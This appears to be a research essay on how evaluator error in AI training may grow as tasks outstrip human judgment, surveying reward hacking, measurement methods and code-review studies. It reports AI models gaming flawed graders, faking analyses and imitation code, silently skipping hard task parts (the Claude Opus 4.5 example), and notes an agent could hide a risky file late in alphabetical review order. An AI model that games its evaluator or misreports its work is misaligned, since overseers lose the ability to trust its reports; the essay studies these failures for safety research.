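# Growth of evaluator error as AI tasks outstrip human judgment

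## What evaluator error is and why its growth matters

Evaluator error is the difference between the score an AI model's work receives and the score a fully informed judge would give it. The evaluator can be a person, another AI model, or the two together. Developers train models on these scores, so a scoring mistake both misstates how good a model is and changes how it later behaves. The mistake is usually small on a short factual question, since a rater can look up the answer. It may be large on a long research project or a program of many thousands of lines, and AI safety researchers have worried for about ten years that it will get larger as models take on harder work.

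### From scores to behavior

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task. Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), describes three steps: give the model an example of the task, score its performance, and adjust the connections inside the model in the direction that would have earned a higher score. Training repeats these steps millions or billions of times. The developer's intention affects this process only through the score, so reinforcement strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behavior, including patterns that nobody wanted. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from this observation.

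A program can compute the score for some tasks, such as winning a game of Go or writing code that passes given tests. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls this an "algorithmic" training signal and contrasts it with a "human" one, which people supply by demonstrating a task or judging attempts at it. People are too slow and expensive to judge every attempt, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) presents this approach as a general research program. Developers can also have a language model grade the work against written instructions, or combine several sources of reward. The example coding agent in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is rewarded with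 the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score.

All of these scores are proxies for quality. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to write. A reward model learns its raters' mistakes and may make new ones on work unlike anything they rated. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses might ordinarily be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may simply pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

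Joar Skalse and colleagues formalized the point in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if no change of behavior that raises the proxy ever lowers the true objective. They proved that, over the set of all possible behaviors, no proxy is unhackable except in trivial cases. Developers therefore cannot hope to find a merely approximate score that is safe to maximize without limit. They can escape the theorem by restricting the behaviors open to the model or by limiting how hard they optimize. The theorem does not establish how much damage a particular proxy does.

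### One report, two models

Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a research report. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, with tools such as a web browser. One section requires a difficult analysis in which the agent must clean a messy dataset and test whether a published finding still holds. The agent is able to do the analysis, but it could also skip it and write a confident paragraph with a plausible number, as if it had done the work.

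An intended-goal model tries to achieve what its developers intended. It does the analysis or, if it can't, reports that it couldn't. An evaluator-modeling model chooses its output by predicting what the evaluator will reward. Cotra drew a similar contrast with a story about an eight-year-old who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "Saints", who want to help the child, and others are "Sycophants", who do whatever will satisfy the child. The child can't tell them apart by interviewing them.

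If the evaluator reruns every analysis, the two models produce the same report. The evaluator-modeling model does the analysis too, because a faked section would get no credit. Both models get the same score, so training doesn't favor either one. If the evaluator instead has twenty minutes and only the finished text, the models still behave alike wherever the evaluator can tell good work from bad. They differ on the analysis, where a good imitation scores as well as real analysis.

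In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through a stricter version of this argument. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera, and a "reporter" that developers train to answer questions about what is happening in the room. The training data are answers that people gave after watching the video. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", passes on what the system has inferred about the room. Another, the "human simulator", works out what a person watching the video would believe. As long as the people make no mistakes, the two give identical answers on the training data, and it is unclear which one training would produce. Once the people make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake, so evaluator error favors the wrong reporter.

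The training advantage of an evaluator-modeling model is the extra average reward it earns over an intended-goal model on the same tasks. It depends on how often the models fail and how often the evaluator misses a faked result. Suppose the evaluator gives 1 to a report whose analysis looks sound and 0 to any other, and either model manages the analysis in a fraction *p* of its attempts. When it fails, an intended-goal model says so and scores 0, while an evaluator-modeling model fakes the analysis, which the evaluator catches with probability *d*. The intended-goal model then averages *p*, and the evaluator-modeling model averages *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so the training advantage is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With *p* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.95, it is 0.005. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.6, it is 0.2, forty times as much.

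These numbers are invented, but two features of the formula carry over to real training. Harder tasks can lower *p* and *d* together, so the advantage of faking can rise faster than either the failure rate or the rate of missed fakes. Better models do not necessarily increase this advantage, because on a fixed set of tasks a more capable agent succeeds more often and has less to fake. The concern therefore depends on developers moving to harder tasks as models improve. Partial credit for an honest admission of failure also reduces the advantage, and removes it once the credit equals the chance that a fake gets through.

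A model can exploit only the part of evaluator error that it can predict, such as a grader's habit of never opening the data files. If a tired rater adds or subtracts a few points at random, the scores become noisier, but no strategy gains from it on average. Evaluator error can also lower the score of good work. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. A model that had discovered heliocentrism would probably score higher by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it. In the running example, the agent might do the analysis properly, find that the published result fails, and score worse because the evaluator believes the result.

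Something close to the running example has already happened. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes a small research project he gave to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded. The task was to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to miss that B is A. Greenblatt told the model to work autonomously and finish the task thoroughly. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its output, usually the harder parts that a program could not easily check. When asked directly whether it had completed the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Greenblatt suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded the model for leaving out the parts where failure would show.

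This is one user's experience, on tasks he chose near the limit of what the models could do, and he is guessing at the cause. He also doubts that the model was deliberately calculating how to get reward. Redwood Research uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a tendency to make work look successful, which may come from a mix of habits that were rewarded in training. A pure evaluator-modeling model is therefore an idealization. Scoring puts the same pressure on a model whether it acts from calculation or habit, because reinforcement acts on what the agent does and not on its reasons.

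### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-check tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish whether a task has clear criteria for success from whether people can judge it reliably. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. But some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group, because people can give a dependable training signal for it without being able to define good prose. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a future model.

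A question can also be crisp but impossible to answer quickly, such as whether a large program does what its specification requires. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from February 2023, Leike gave the example of a model that writes an entire codebase containing many subtle bugs. The useful category for a forecast is therefore hard-to-check tasks, whether crisp or fuzzy, on which competent evaluators with ordinary time and tools often cannot tell good work from bad.

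The research report contains all of these. A reader can see in a minute whether the prose is clear (fuzzy, easy) and whether a figure in the text matches the table beside it (crisp, easy). Checking whether the agent really ran the analysis may take an afternoon with the files (crisp, hard). Even after that check, specialists may disagree about whether the conclusion follows from the evidence (fuzzy, hard). An overall grade blends these judgments, and if the evaluator is reliable only on the easy ones, training will improve the prose and the tables more dependably than the science. Bowkis and colleagues add that the errors left after training on human approval will resemble those that reviewers miss, since the model loses reward for the errors they catch.

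People sometimes discover the mistake later. A company that acts on a bad report may find out within the year, and Christiano and colleagues similarly allow that people could judge economic policy by watching growth over several years. Feedback that slow is of little use for training, which needs very large numbers of scores quickly. Greenblatt's forecast also depends on how hard the work is to check. He gives about a 70 percent chance that the behavior he saw will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thinks similar behavior will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

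### How the worry arose

Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 under the name "scalable oversight", using the example of a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, they wrote, the robot's objective would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the developer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The obstacle at that stage was mainly time, since the user could have judged the office correctly with a long enough inspection.

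Two papers in the autumn of 2018 addressed the harder case, in which the evaluator could not judge the work even with plenty of time. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave the security of a large computer network as an example. They warned that a system trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, were more hopeful. They assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, and proposed that models trained on easier tasks could help people evaluate harder ones. They noted that this assumption fails when the answer is a bare yes or no, because the evaluator has nothing to inspect. Attaching an explanation usually makes the answer easier to evaluate than to produce again. Similarly,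 a single number in the research report is easier to trust when it comes with its code and data.

Cotra's 2022 essay shifted the concern from inaccurate scores to what capable models would learn from them. She argued that a model with a good understanding of its own training would "play the training game", making its behavior look as desirable as possible and disregarding its developers' intent where the two conflict. Honesty could at best score as well as this strategy, and only if the training data contained no situation in which the model could tell that dishonesty would earn a higher reward. Some researchers replied that honesty or obedience might be especially easy for training to find, so a model could learn it despite a somewhat lower reward. Cotra found this unpersuasive. The reply still has some force, because reward is not the only influence on what a model learns. *The behavioral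 selection model for predicting AI motivations* acknowledges that developers rarely train a model all the way to the highest-scoring behavior, and that habits from its earlier training on human text can survive.

By 2023, Leike had argued that AI progress raises the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, but not of the tasks people can reliably evaluate. He expected training on human feedback to start failing once AI could do tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. Collin Burns and colleagues relied on the same condition in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), writing that human feedback is very effective when evaluators can tell good behavior from bad. Models have improved enormously since then, but *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reports that the most advanced systems still exploit flawed scores, and that each repair tends to bring new forms of gaming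 in places the evaluator was not watching.

Leike's diagram has no units on its axes, but a forecast needs them. Does evaluator error grow as agents take on longer projects, expert science and larger programs, or do evaluators improve fast enough to prevent this? If it grows, can AIs predict enough of the error for training to favor those that model the evaluator over those that pursue the intended goal? How much of the error can AI-assisted oversight remove, given that the assistants also learned from imperfect scores?

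## How to measure the gap between reward and real quality

The score an evaluator gives to a piece of work has three parts:

score = quality + predictable error + noise

Quality here is the fully informed judge's score, and the other two terms make up evaluator error. Predictable error depends on some feature of the task or the work, as when an evaluator habitually marks answers up for being long. Noise is the remaining error, which changes from one grading to the next.

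These parts affect training differently. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Differences in quality push the model toward better work. Noise mostly cancels over many such comparisons and mainly slows learning. Predictable error doesn't cancel, but some of it is harmless. A grader who adds five points to every attempt also raises the average by five, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can exploit predictable error that differs between attempts at the same task, by learning to produce the kind of attempt the grader overrates.

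*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, gives a simple measure for pass/fail scores. Suppose a grader accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *r* of right ones, and nothing else about an answer affects its chances. A right answer then earns 1 − *r* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so right answers lead by 1 − *a* − *r*. In theory, the model learns at a speed proportional to that lead, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, still rose from about 5 to 72 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. Reversed rewards harmed other models more, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent reversed, although the formula predicts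 only slower learning at that rate.

### Two graders with the same error rate

Suppose two people grade the research reports from the earlier example. Each gives a report 1 if they find no flaw and 0 otherwise, and each misses 20 percent of flaws. One grader is hurried and misses flaws at random. The other reads carefully but never opens the data files, so always misses one class of flaw, analyses that the agent never ran. These make up a fifth of all flaws when training begins.

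| | Hurried grader | Grader who never opens the files |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws missed when training begins | 20% | 20% |
| Average reward for skipping the analysis | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average reward for skipping some other part | 0.2 | 0 |
| Flaws missed once the agent skips only analyses | 20% | 100% |
| Flaws missed at the start by two such graders together | 4% | 20% |

If the agent would succeed at the analysis 60 percent of the time, doing the work earns an average reward of 0.6 from either grader. Skipping it earns only 0.2 from the hurried grader, so training with that grader pushes the agent to do the work, as it would at any success rate above 20 percent. The grader who never opens the files gives a reward of 1 for skipping, so training pushes the agent to skip the analysis unless it is certain to succeed.

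The hurried grader's random misses still do some harm, because they all favor flawed work. By the earlier formula, an agent that fakes the analysis only after failing has a training advantage of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 with this grader and 0.4 with the other. Random misses therefore reward faking on average, even if the model can't predict which fakes will pass, but a consistent blind spot rewards it five times as much.

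Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared different kinds of checker error by training two small models on long decimal sums. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted any answer close to the correct one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50, and the models stopped improving too early. Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" also stalled progress, though the models still did mostly sound arithmetic after the word. When the checker accepted any answer that contained "python", accuracy collapsed because the models began to write imitation code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6 percent in that case, against 85.6 percent with a correct checker.

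The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the zone of accepted near misses to cover only one side of the correct answer. The checker initially made fewer errors, but training went worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the models' estimates in one direction. For word triggers, the outcome depended on how often the model already used them and whether answers containing them were usually better or worse than average. Common phrases that went with bad answers caused collapse, while rare ones faded away.

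A persistent evaluator error does not always distort what a model learns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two versions of a small coding model trained on 250 programming tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with roughly a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time. They inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the programs they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Yet the two versions finished within about 0.2 points of each other on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps. The model already wrote these wrong programs before training, and nothing suggests that it learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

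Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a longer run might have found the pattern. Whether an evaluator's errors can be exploited therefore depends on the model too, so an evaluator that was safe for one generation of models may not be safe for the next. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on the trained model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. An increase is the most direct sign that the model has found something to exploit. Few studies do this. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and none of the 46 trains on long agentic tasks.

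### Measuring the gap without an answer key

Grading the same work several times shows how much random noise the grades contain. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked language models whether pieces of chip-design code were correct or buggy. Three of the models judged each piece five times. Each model's five verdicts agreed on 93 to 94 percent of the pieces, so a majority vote did not improve accuracy. Regrading cannot separate real quality from predictable error, because the average of many grades still contains both. Researchers need an independent source of truth to tell them apart.

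**Planted flaws.** Researchers can insert known flaws into sound work and count how many the evaluator finds. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, altering some passages and deleting others, and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71 errors at about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions. These seven may matter more for training than the other 93, because a model trained on such reviews would lose reward for the errors reviewers catch but not for leaving out things they miss, much as Greenblatt's agent left out parts of its project.

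Making good flaws takes more work than running the reviewers. Litvak's first set of flaws was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them. *FLAWS* (2025) also plants errors in scientific papers, using AI models to write the errors. When it extended the method beyond machine learning, only 7 percent of GPT-5's errors and 32 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's passed the quality filters.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud had both kinds for 42 chip designs, where the natural bugs were mistakes made by code-writing models. On those designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. The difference was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested a system that translates questions into database queries. A model judge's checks stopped 70 to 90 percent of the planted errors,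 but the system's overall score held back only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that the model really produced. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), however, experts could not reliably tell planted bugs from supposedly natural ones, though the comparison bugs came from a collection that the paper itself calls synthetic. Even natural bugs come from models that have not trained against the evaluator being tested, and flaws that survived such training would probably be harder still to find.

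Counting only caught flaws can also make an evaluator that rejects nearly everything look good. Mahmud therefore paired each buggy module with a correct one, and found that the reviewers rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs only 59 times. Some rejections of buggy code cited defects that did not exist. The answer key also wrongly listed six harmless simulator quirks as bugs, which accounted for half of all the missed bugs before Mahmud removed them.

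A developer can measure the gap with a stronger panel by paying several specialists to regrade a sample of already scored work, with more time and full access to the files. This measures the gap on the outputs that matter, including flaws that nobody thought to plant. It takes many expert hours, and it works only if the experts are right. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared pairs of AI-written research reports agreed with one another 58 percent of the time, when chance agreement on a choice between two would be about 50 percent. The developer can at least see when experts disagree, but if the whole panel misses the same flaw, the measured gap will be too small. Replacing the people with AI models may not help much, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provided about as much independent information as two.

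**Non-experts against experts.** Researchers can choose tasks that experts can judge and ask non-experts to supervise a model on them. This design is usually called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) traces it to work by Cotra in 2021 and by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, and measures the difference between results under non-expert and expert supervision. Bowkis and colleagues propose the same design for testing oversight on fuzzy research tasks. Sandwiching lets researchers study today what may happen when models know more than every available evaluator, and test whether a given kind of help closes the gap. It is less informative about the size of the future gap, because non-experts lack knowledge that someone else already has and can explain, while future experts may face arguments that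 nobody can explain to them. Non-experts may also defer to an assistant that is usually right, which is one of the difficulties that motivate *Confirmation bias* (2025).

**Later outcomes.** Judgments can sometimes be checked against what eventually happens. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a web page to randomly chosen users and see which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen people with at least two years' experience of such tests predicted the results of 50 that had already finished. They were right 48.5 percent of the time. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right, and the predictions they felt most confident about were no more accurate. Fifty tests is a small sample, but an expert panel here would have given reasonably stable verdicts that carried almost no information about which version did better. Using finished tests avoids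 the long wait for results, which is otherwise the main drawback of this method. The results can still mislead, because luck affects them and companies usually learn only what happened to the ideas they tried. A report with a faked analysis may also reach the right conclusion by accident.

**Research past the cutoff.** Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Testers would give the model the project's early notes and code, let it continue, and compare its work with what the human researchers found. To test an evaluator this way, they would also have to hide the human researchers' results from the evaluator. This design is closer than the others to real scientific work with a known outcome, but the supply of projects is limited because each new model has a later cutoff, which rules out older projects.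 Weaker, older models have more usable projects. A web search can leak the answer, the published result may be wrong, and a model that takes a different but sound route may lose credit for it. Finished projects are also mostly ones that worked.

**Impossible tasks** test whether a model fakes its work and whether the evaluator notices. For example, a task might require a report on a dataset that does not exist. If the model claims to have analyzed the dataset, every point it earns for the analysis is evaluator error. Such tasks are inexpensive and need no expert panel, and developers already use them to count how often models cheat. The rates do not carry over directly to ordinary work, because honest effort cannot succeed on an impossible task, so the model gains the most from faking. A capable model may also recognize the test and behave better than usual.

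The designs partly make up for one another's weaknesses. An inexpensive test with planted flaws can show which kinds of flaws an evaluator misses, and a small expert panel can then check whether those flaws have become more common in the trained model's own work.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many researchers expect evaluators to keep up with AI because checking work is usually easier than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. Similarly, a team might need years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a program can make checking even easier. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily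 people can verify it.

In computer science, the formal version of the argument concerns NP, a class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Solving some of them is widely believed to take far longer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone with a checker can produce a solution by trying candidates until one passes, so checking saves the work of searching. This works only if the check is exact. When the checker is an approximate judge of quality, as in creative writing, choosing the candidates it rates highly raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good result. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates this computational asymmetry from two others that go by the same name: the ease of recognizing a fact compared with recalling it, and the ability to recognize great art without being able to make it. Evidence for one of the three is weak evidence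 for the others.

There is also direct evidence from difficult mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps. Each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a weak test, because a model that approved every step would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps it had written correctly, making the two shares equal. The models' results are encouraging, but they show little about how many wrong steps the models approved.

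Critics of the argument point out that NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the argument implies nothing about tasks outside NP. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. An evaluator can reasonably respond by sending back anything too complicated to check and asking for a simpler version or a proof. This works as long as good simple solutions exist, though the evaluator will lose some good work that is hard to explain. Wei himself lists tasks where checking is as hard as doing the work, or harder. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that anyone could propose in a sentence would take years to test.

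Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "checking". Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually easy, even in a long program, and this is the main reason to hope that AI reviewers can help. Certifying that no serious flaw remains is much harder. Suppose a report contains one false claim and the evaluator has time to check 20 claims chosen at random. If the report makes 40 claims, the evaluator misses the false one half the time, and if it makes 400, 95 percent of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses a Bayesian model to reach the same conclusion that, with a fixed checking budget, a pass is weaker evidence of sound work as the work gets longer, especially when errors are rare.

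Two other replies concern the effort that checking takes. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking becomes easy only after someone has written down what counts as correct, and that writing this down is itself a production task in which things can be left out. A layperson who looks at Wei's website can see that the pages load, but would have to think of password storage before checking it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that a better model lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little effort, while someone must still check them one by one.

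In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. Stronger checkers were more accurate on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard ones accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent. Current models would do far better on the same problems, but the pattern would still matter if it recurred on harder ones.

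Wei's claim compares the difficulty of checking with the difficulty of producing, but evaluator error depends on how hard checking is in absolute terms. Checking could remain easier than producing on every task and still become less accurate as the tasks get harder.

### What would count as the gap widening

Whether the gap is growing depends on which tasks are measured. The simplest measure is the average error on a fixed set of tasks, but this can hide a decline in the evaluator's ability to catch mistakes. Suppose the weaker model gets half of its answers wrong and the stronger one a fifth. At Zhou and colleagues' two detection rates, the checker would approve a wrong answer on 16 percent of the weaker model's attempts (0.5 × 0.32) and about 17 percent of the stronger one's (0.2 × 0.83). The average error barely changes because the stronger model makes fewer mistakes, even though the chance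 that a given mistake passes rises from 32 to 83 percent.

To remove this effect, the tester picks tasks on which the newest model succeeds about half the time and replaces them as models improve. With success held at one half, the training advantage from the earlier formula is (1 − *d*)/2, where *d* is the chance that the evaluator catches a fake. Any change in this value therefore comes from the evaluator, and a rise would mean that evaluators are falling behind the models. The value would not measure how much this matters in training, since a developer might train mostly on tasks with reliable automatic checks.

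The forecast therefore also needs the exploitable error on each kind of task, weighted by that task's share of training. Suppose 90 percent of training uses tasks with an exploitable error of 0.01 and the rest uses hard-to-check tasks with an error of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.029. If the hard-to-check share rises to 40 percent, the average becomes 0.086, about three times as large, although no evaluator is worse at any task. It would be more accurate to weight each task by how much it changes the model, because the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt earns the same score. Developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate them.

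For predicting what training will favor, the best definition of a widening gap is an increase in this weighted exploitable error. Error on today's hardest tasks is easier for outsiders to measure and may give earlier warning, since those tasks tend to become a larger part of later training.

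## How well people find defects in large machine-written codebases

Software should be a favorable case for evaluators, because programmers have long checked one another's work and can run a program to see what it does. On most teams, a programmer proposes each change as a "pull request", which shows the added and deleted lines. A colleague reads it, comments on any problems, and either approves it or asks for revisions. The team then merges approved changes into the shared codebase. If a developer trains a model on these verdicts, every defect the reviewer misses becomes evaluator error.

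*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarizes earlier experiments on code review. Reviewers did worse on larger and more complex changes, and they struggled with defects that they could recognize only by combining information from several parts of a program. People with more working memory found more of these scattered defects, so the difficulty seems to depend partly on how much a reviewer can keep in mind at once.

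### What reviewers catch in a small change

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the clearest detection rates, from a controlled experiment on ordinary code, without AI. In the experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change spread over five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. Two of the files contained a planted bug. In one, a discount rule left out customers at membership level 2, and in the other, a missing "break" statement doubled the shipping cost for parcels to the UK. The first bug was found by 52 participants and the second by 50, while 26 found both and 30 found neither.

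Reviewers missed each bug about half the time, even though both are common programming mistakes and the whole change was only about 250 lines long. The researchers excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task, so hurried reviewers might do worse.

The order of the files also mattered. Of the 56 people who saw the discount file first, 34 (61 percent) found its bug, compared with 18 of the 50 (36 percent) who saw it last. The difference for the missing "break" was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them thought the position of the bugs had made no difference. This error is easy to predict because review tools usually list files alphabetically. An agent could lower the chance of losing reward for its riskiest file by giving it a name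 late in the alphabet.

Those viewing times also give a rough reading speed. The two files with bugs had about 45 lines each, so participants spent a minute on every five to seven lines, or a little less if two files shared the screen. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) allowed a similar pace in the eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, giving participants up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. At eight lines a minute, a change of 5,000 lines would take more than ten hours to read once.

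In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, neither years of programming nor years of reviewing predicted who would find the bugs. Experience may have more influence on whether people read the code. In a survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25 percent of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. The share was between 10 and 13 percent in every group with up to seven years' experience, and 50 percent or more among people with at least eight, though these groups were small. Almost all respondents had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

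Recent experiments on AI-written code have mostly tested whether reviewers behave differently when they believe an AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues showed 32 practitioners code written by people, with some passages falsely labeled as written by a language model. Participants spent more time looking at the labeled passages, up to 60 percent more in the more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they did not inspect those passages more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found.

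Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran a larger experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with the author's stated seniority and use of AI assigned at random. Disclosing the use of AI did not detectably change the ratings. Reviewers rated the same code higher for quality, readability and security when it was attributed to a senior engineer rather than a junior one, though the effect was modest, at about 0.15 standard deviations on the combined rating. The researchers did not report detection rates either, but some participants left no comment on code with planted bugs, and the researchers had to make commenting compulsory partway through.

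*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues that comes closer to measuring detection. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions, some of which were wrong. The label "human" or "AI" had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The effect of complexity agrees with older research on size and complexity, and it matters more for the forecast than the labels do. None of these experiments used a change of thousands of lines, so detection rates at that scale are extrapolations.

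### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to accept, so they are well placed to judge whether a change is good enough. In March 2026, METR, which measures what AI models can do, published a comparison of maintainers' verdicts with an automatic grader's. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A model writes a change to resolve each issue, and the grader runs tests to check the change.

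METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Five models wrote the pull requests, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has since been superseded. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the grader's tests. METR included those 31 to check whether the grader was rejecting good work, and found that it rarely was.

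The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR treated 68 percent as the best rate to expect and scaled the AI results to it, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50. On this scale, merge rates averaged about 24 points below the automatic grader's scores. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

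METR did not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks they normally use. The missing chance to revise matters less for training. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, an agent receives the same reward for a passing change whether the maintainers would merge it or send it back, so the reward does not teach it the difference.

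The study offers little evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a gap that is widening, steady or shrinking. The tasks were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, so the maintainers were judging work they could read in full.

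### How much of the code people still read

AI has greatly increased the amount of code that reviewers are asked to check for defects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

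Automatic reviewers took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a reviewer's written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Reviewers silently approved about half, as before. Silence doesn't prove that a reviewer skipped the code, since some changes need no comment. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while silently approving twice as many, which suggests that reviewers were spreading the same amount of attention over more code.

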